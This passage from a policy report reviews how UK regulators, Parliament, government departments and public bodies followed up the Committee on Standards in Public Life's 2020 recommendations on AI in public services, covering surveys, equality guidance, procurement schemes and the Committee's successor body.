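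The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, supported the white paper's principles but foresaw practical problems. It could regulate barristers but not the companies that made their software, so a flaw in the software might be nobody's responsibility. The various legal regulators might also treat the same product differently. The Board thought the proposed duty would require it to consider the principles in every regulatory action. It doubted that it had the expertise or resources to do this when few barristers used AI.

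Most regulators could name sources of advice, and almost all relied mainly on other regulators, through forums such as the ICO's working group on AI. Several wanted more support. The Nursing and Midwifery Council suggested a pooled team of experts, and the CQC wanted a central advisory group. The Office for Statistics Regulation said that an assurance body, as the Committee had recommended, would help it regulate the use of AI in statistics. The Food Standards Agency complained that existing guidance was "crowded, inconsistent" and of little practical use.

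The survey is better evidence of what regulators wanted than of how well they were doing, because they were describing their own work and almost half of those asked did not reply. A regulator that had done nothing had less reason to answer, so the proportion that had made no changes may well be higher than three in 25. The questions also changed between the two surveys, which makes progress hard to measure. But the complaints about skills are credible, because DSIT's research for the white paper had found possible gaps in expertise and capacity at many regulators.

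### Parliament and the search for an AI bill

The Committee on Standards in Public Life (CSPL) also gave evidence to Parliament. The House of Commons science committee accepted submissions to its inquiry until 25 November 2022, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. *CSPL submission to Science and Technology Committee inquiry on Governance of AI* relied on the findings and recommendations of the 2020 report.

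By August 2023 the Committee on Standards in Public Life was more critical. In its *submission to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee Inquiry*, which dealt with large language models, it said that most regulators lacked the expertise and resources to respond to generative AI. It complained that the CDEI's functions were still unclear, and said this might leave a "significant gap" in regulation. It also repeated its contrast between medicine and policing, citing Cambridge researchers who had called police use of facial recognition "unlawful and unethical".

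Other witnesses to the Commons inquiry wanted the government to go further. Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy called for a binding statutory framework and mandatory transparency rules. The IET, a professional body for engineers, asked for new legislation and better guidance in its *Governance of artificial intelligence inquiry* (2022). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that studies extreme risks, came closest to the Committee's idea of an adviser. In its *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, it said regulators needed a wider system around them to supply expertise and find gaps.

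The Commons science committee shared some of these concerns. In an interim report of August 2023, it warned that regulation must not fall "irretrievably behind" the technology, as SCL's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI* (2023) reported. The committee urged the government to introduce a narrowly focused AI bill that autumn, but ministers did not.

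In February 2024, the Lords communications committee supported the white paper's general approach but criticised slow progress on central support, which it considered essential to the whole scheme. As late as November 2023, regulators did not know what state the central functions were in or how they would operate. This matters for recommendation 4 because DSIT told the Committee that same month that these functions included the assurance role.

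In response to such criticism, the government offered regulators the £10 million and asked some of them to set out their plans for AI by April 2024, but it put off the statutory duty. The Commons science committee called the £10 million clearly insufficient in its final report in May 2024.

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the policy of regulating most AI through existing regulators. In the King's Speech that month, the new government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. Such a law would cover a small number of companies and do little to help a regulator oversee a council or a hospital. The government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, and Keir Starmer, prime minister at the time of the speech, had left office by August 2026.

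Labour created a new body to work with regulators, the Regulatory Innovation Office, in October 2024. It sits inside DSIT and aims to help new technologies reach the market faster by reducing the burden of regulation. It is therefore no closer than the CDEI's successor to being the independent adviser the Committee had in mind.

As late as January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the financial authorities' "wait-and-see" approach to AI was exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. They included the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which are among the country's best-resourced regulators. Smaller regulators, with less money and fewer specialists, are unlikely to be better prepared.

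Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative backbench peer, has proposed the body closest to the adviser that the Committee recommended. In November 2023 he introduced a bill to create an AI Authority, which would, among other tasks, look for gaps in regulators' responsibilities and make sure that regulators took account of AI. The bill passed the House of Lords in May 2024 but fell when Parliament dissolved for the election. He introduced it again in March 2025, without government backing.

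## The Committee's follow-up on guidance, purchasing and public bodies

The Committee on Standards in Public Life could not compel anybody to follow its advice, or even to report on it. It relied on its chair speaking in public, and on writing letters and publishing the replies. An organisation that ignored a letter risked little. In 2024 the Committee named the public bodies that had replied, but not those that hadn't.

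Lord Evans returned to the report in a House of Lords debate on AI policy on 25 May 2022. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate*, he began by declaring that he advised two companies that use AI, Luminance Technologies and Darktrace. He still thought sector regulators were better than a central one in most areas, because AI would become part of the ordinary work of every industry.

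He was less satisfied with purchasing. The public sector was buying more AI and could use its spending to encourage systems whose decisions people can explain, but the Committee had found evidence in 2020 that government was not doing so. "I am not sure that we are doing this as well as we should," he said. He did not raise mandatory impact assessments or the seven recommendations to service providers that the government had left unanswered a year earlier.

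Evans tried again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, with an article on the Committee's blog. He wrote that government and regulators "need to act swiftly" to keep up, and promised a round table that autumn on whether the UK was developing rules that would give the public confidence, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Standards watchdog acknowledges "potentially huge benefits" of AI to public sector*. By August the plan had changed to a seminar and a written update in the new year, according to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Submission to Lords Communications and Digital Committee Inquiry on Large Language Models* (2023). The Committee published the update but did not mention a seminar or a round table in it.

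### The update of March 2024

The Committee published its update on 6 March 2024, when Evans was no longer chair. It described the document as a summary of what others had told it and "not an assessment of the current AI policy framework". The update reported the answers to each of the Committee's questions, mostly without comment. The Committee also put the full replies on its website.

There is a case for this restraint, since the Committee on Standards in Public Life could not inspect anyone's AI systems and any verdict on how well they worked would have rested on the same letters. But it could still have compared what it asked for in 2020 with what the government said it had done. It did not do this consistently, so readers could easily miss gaps between the two. For example, the Committee repeated in the update that it had asked the government to clarify which ethical principles applied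 to public-sector AI, but did not report whether the government had done so.

In places the Committee also overstated what the government had told it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had written that the ATRS included information on impact assessments, "linking to" recommendations 2 and 7. The Committee wrote that the ATRS also included information on "relevant legal requirements" and was "in line with" both recommendations. The mention of legal requirements matters because recommendation 2 was about legal compliance, and the ATRS template has no field for a tool's legal basis.

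### What public bodies said

The survey of public bodies was the Committee's only systematic check on recommendations 9 to 15. On 4 July 2023 Evans sent nine questions to the heads of 31 organisations, made up of government departments, NHS England and a selection of councils and police forces. He asked first whether they used AI to aid decisions, and then how they made sure that their use was legal. The other seven questions each matched one of the recommendations. He gave them until 15 September to reply.

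Thirteen bodies replied: nine from central government, two councils (Birmingham and Cornwall) and two police forces (Kent and West Midlands). One of the 13, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, sent a nil return, meaning that it did not use AI in decisions. NHS England did not reply, although health was one of the two fields where the Committee had found AI furthest advanced. The Home Office does not appear among the respondents either, although the Committee had used its visa tool as an example of the danger of biased data. The Committee did not survey private contractors, to whom the recommendations applied equally.

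The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, were both using AI and gave some of the fuller answers.

| What the Committee recommended | DWP's answer, as summarised | HMRC's answer, as summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks to public standards at the design stage (9) | Has added fairness, human review and explainability to its data protection assessments | Uses a handbook and checklist for predictive models; a committee considers effects on trust in the tax system |
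| Tackle bias and discrimination (10) | A board reviews its equality analysis and reports to Parliament each year | None |
| Allocate and document responsibility (11) | Is developing a live list of AI systems in use | Applies IT testing, quality assurance and the same handbook |
| Monitor systems in use (12) | Tests and monitors models for bias and accuracy | None |
| Set up oversight (13) | Has a steering board and an advisory group | Has a data science and AI board, with an ethics working group |
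| Tell people how to appeal (14) | Does not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying payments | Keeps a human involved in compliance cases |
| Train staff continuously (15) | Is planning a data literacy programme | Treats AI as a profession and recruits specialists |

DWP and HMRC had set up some of the arrangements the Committee wanted, but they did not explain how people could challenge a decision through an independent and transparent procedure, as the Committee had asked. They answered that a human was involved in making the decision, which does not help someone who thinks the human was wrong or relied too heavily on the computer. The Department for Transport came closer, saying that it gave people privacy information about automated decisions, as data protection law requires. None of the answers in the update describes an independent route of appeal.

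DWP has since explained more clearly what it tells claimants. In January 2026 a minister said that DWP automated some decisions, though it did not use AI to automate decisions about access to its services, and that it told customers when it had made an automated decision about them (Parallel Parliament). That assurance was about automated decisions, but recommendation 14 also covers AI-assisted ones, such as when an employee refuses a request for a Universal Credit advance after DWP's model has flagged it.

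Kent Police was exploring AI but had not put any into use. It had recruited someone to work on AI and robotics, and was developing a model to help decide which crimes were most likely to be solvable. If the model learned from past investigations, it might steer officers away from crimes that police had rarely solved because they had rarely tried. This was the right time for the assessment in recommendation 9, which is supposed to happen while a project is still being designed, but the update has no information on whether Kent had carried one out.

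The questionnaire was partly to blame, because Evans had asked organisations not yet using AI in decisions to skip the remaining questions. Those still designing a system therefore did not have to explain how they were assessing it. A larger survey from the same period suggests that this left out a lot of activity. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found that 37% of responding government bodies had deployed AI. Horton (2024) reported in *AI not widely used in government* that about 70% of the 87 bodies were piloting or planning it, and only 21% had an AI strategy.

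The Committee listed West Midlands Police among the respondents but summarised none of its answers, even though policing was the field that had worried the Committee most in 2020.

The replies are reasonable evidence that an organisation had a board, a handbook or a plan, but poor evidence of whether any of these worked. DWP told the Committee about annual reports to Parliament on how its data analytics affected vulnerable claimants and groups protected by equality law. But the Public Law Project, a legal charity, found that DWP's annual report of July 2024 described the safeguards only in general terms and lacked the analysis of bias that DWP had promised. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in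 its automated systems, says committee*.

The Ministry of Justice supplied one of the few findings in the survey that were not self-assessments. Government auditors had praised its work on data ethics and risk assessment, but told it to develop its AI strategy and its approach to risk further. The Committee would have learned more by asking every organisation for its latest audit.

### Guidance on equality law

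The Committee wanted the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) to explain how public bodies using AI should comply with the Equality Act. The EHRC paused the work in 2020 and published its guidance on 1 September 2022, more than two and a half years after the Committee's report. In *Equality watchdog takes action to address discrimination in use of artificial intelligence* (2022), the EHRC also announced that it would monitor how public bodies used AI.

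The Committee told the House of Lords in August 2023 that it was "glad to see" the guidance. In its 2021 reply, the government had said that the work came directly from the Committee's request. The guidance also explains a legal duty that the EHRC can enforce, so ignoring the guidance is riskier for a public body than ignoring a set of ethical principles.

The EHRC's *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2022) is narrower than the guidance the Committee had asked for. It has two pages. One introduces AI, its benefits and its risks, and the other covers the public sector equality duty rather than the whole Equality Act. In 2026 the guide's "last updated" date was still the day of publication, three months before the release of ChatGPT.

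In September 2024 the EHRC published further advice on building equality into policy, including decisions to buy or use AI, which it announced in *New guidance on AI and equality available to public sector bodies*. One of its solicitors, Ali-Adib (2025), listed a ten-step guide for public bodies in England and six case studies on how councils can meet the equality duty when they commission and use AI, in *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*. Council officers buying AI will probably find the case studies more useful than the 2022 guide. Both deal with the equality duty, though, and the broader guidance on discrimination that the Committee wanted is harder to find.

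### Buying AI

The Committee saw purchasing as a form of "soft regulation". If public bodies gave ethical standards real weight when they scored bids, companies would have a commercial reason to meet them without Parliament having to pass a law. The Committee therefore recommended writing those standards into tenders and contracts (recommendation 5). It also recommended helping buyers find products that met them (recommendation 6).

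In November 2023 Simon Tse, chief executive of the Crown Commercial Service, the government's purchasing agency, described progress on both recommendations. The procurement guidelines of June 2020 advised buyers to consider the "ethicalness" of a supplier, for example by asking whether it had dealt with bias in its data, and to include this in the contract "where suitable". For recommendation 6, he pointed to the AI marketplace that the government had cited in 2021, which had a baseline ethical standard. He added that new suppliers could register at any time.

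Tse's letter also reads, "we said in our report that more could be done" for buyers looking for ethical products, "which has not been done". The agency had written no such report, but the Committee had, so the sentence probably came from the Committee's own notes and somebody at the agency left it in the reply. It is therefore weak evidence that the agency thought it had failed. But Tse signed the letter without disputing the point, and went on to say that the agency intended to write guidance for buyers that would cover ethical requirements. The Committee left the criticism out of its March 2024 update and mentioned only the marketplace and its baseline standard.

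DSIT announced a more ambitious plan in February 2024. AI Management Essentials would set a minimum standard of good practice for companies that sell AI, and DSIT said it would consult on making it compulsory for government suppliers. The draft, published that November, was a questionnaire for companies to assess their own management of AI. It did not evaluate products, so it would have done little to meet recommendation 6. But making it a condition of winning government contracts would have come closer to meeting recommendation 5 than any earlier measure.

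Most of the 65 responses to the consultation were favourable. An overwhelming majority agreed that a procurement requirement would encourage companies to manage AI responsibly. Most also acknowledged that it could harm competition, because small firms would find the form harder to complete than large ones. Others pointed out that somebody would have to audit the answers. Suggestions for reducing the burden on small firms included lighter requirements for smaller companies or for cheaper contracts, and a gradual introduction.

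In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) dropped the scheme. Its *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) announced that it would neither publish the tool nor require it in procurement. DSIT accepted that one questionnaire could not suit organisations of every size, and planned simpler guidance for small and medium-sized firms that use AI. That may well help those firms, but it gives public buyers no leverage over their suppliers. DSIT had cited the scheme to the Committee two years earlier as evidence of progress, and had offered no other plan for a compulsory standard across public procurement.

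Buyers may also have less influence over suppliers than the Committee assumed. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025) recorded concern that a few large technology companies dominated the AI market, and that government purchasing was not getting the best from all suppliers. A council is unlikely to get one of these companies to change its standard contract. Central government might succeed if departments bargained together, but in March 2025 its framework for buying AI was still a plan.

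### One set of ethical principles

In its 2024 reply, DSIT did not address the Committee's request to clarify how the three existing sets of ethical principles fitted together. By then the government had added two more sets. The 2023 white paper had five principles for regulators, and guidance for officials on generative AI had "ten common principles", according to Whittaker's *Generative AI framework for Government published*.

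In 2025 the UK Government broadened the guidance for officials to cover other kinds of AI and published it as the *AI Playbook*. It explains what AI can and cannot do, and how to reduce the risks. This is useful progress on the second half of the Committee's recommendation 1, which asked for clearer guidance. The first half was about helping the public understand the principles that governed the use of AI on their behalf, which the Playbook is unlikely to do because it is written for civil servants.

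Officials were still working on common standards in 2026. A panel of outside experts advising the Government Digital Service on responsible AI first met in March. Part of its chair's June report, *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026), discussed what "responsible AI" means. Local government was further behind. In July, the local government ministry announced workshops to find out whether it could set a baseline for responsible AI across all councils, and it eventually aimed to produce a template policy (MHCLG Digital, *From engagement to delivery*, 2026).

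### The Committee's successor

The Ethics and Integrity Commission replaced the Committee in October 2025 and inherited the Nolan Principles, but it has not made AI a priority. In its first year it launched two reviews, of lobbying and of public ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about public services. Its chief executive, Stu Sterling, described both in *The Ethics & Integrity Commission, One Year On* in October 2026. He also wrote that the Commission was preparing guidance on the codes of ethical conduct that public authorities would have to adopt under a bill then in its final stages in Parliament.

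When the Commission announced its first annual letter to the Prime Minister that month, it singled out lobbying and standards in local government as areas needing faster reform (*Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards*). Nine days later its chair, Doug Chalmers, did mention AI, but as a tool. His article *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* called for an "AI-enabled digital platform" to combine a register of lobbyists with departments' records of their meetings.

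The review of ombudsmen, due in early 2027, could still matter for recommendation 14. The Commission is examining whether ombudsmen could catch systemic failings earlier by linking complaints that point to the same problem. A faulty algorithm can make the same mistake in thousands of cases, but each person affected may see only their own case.
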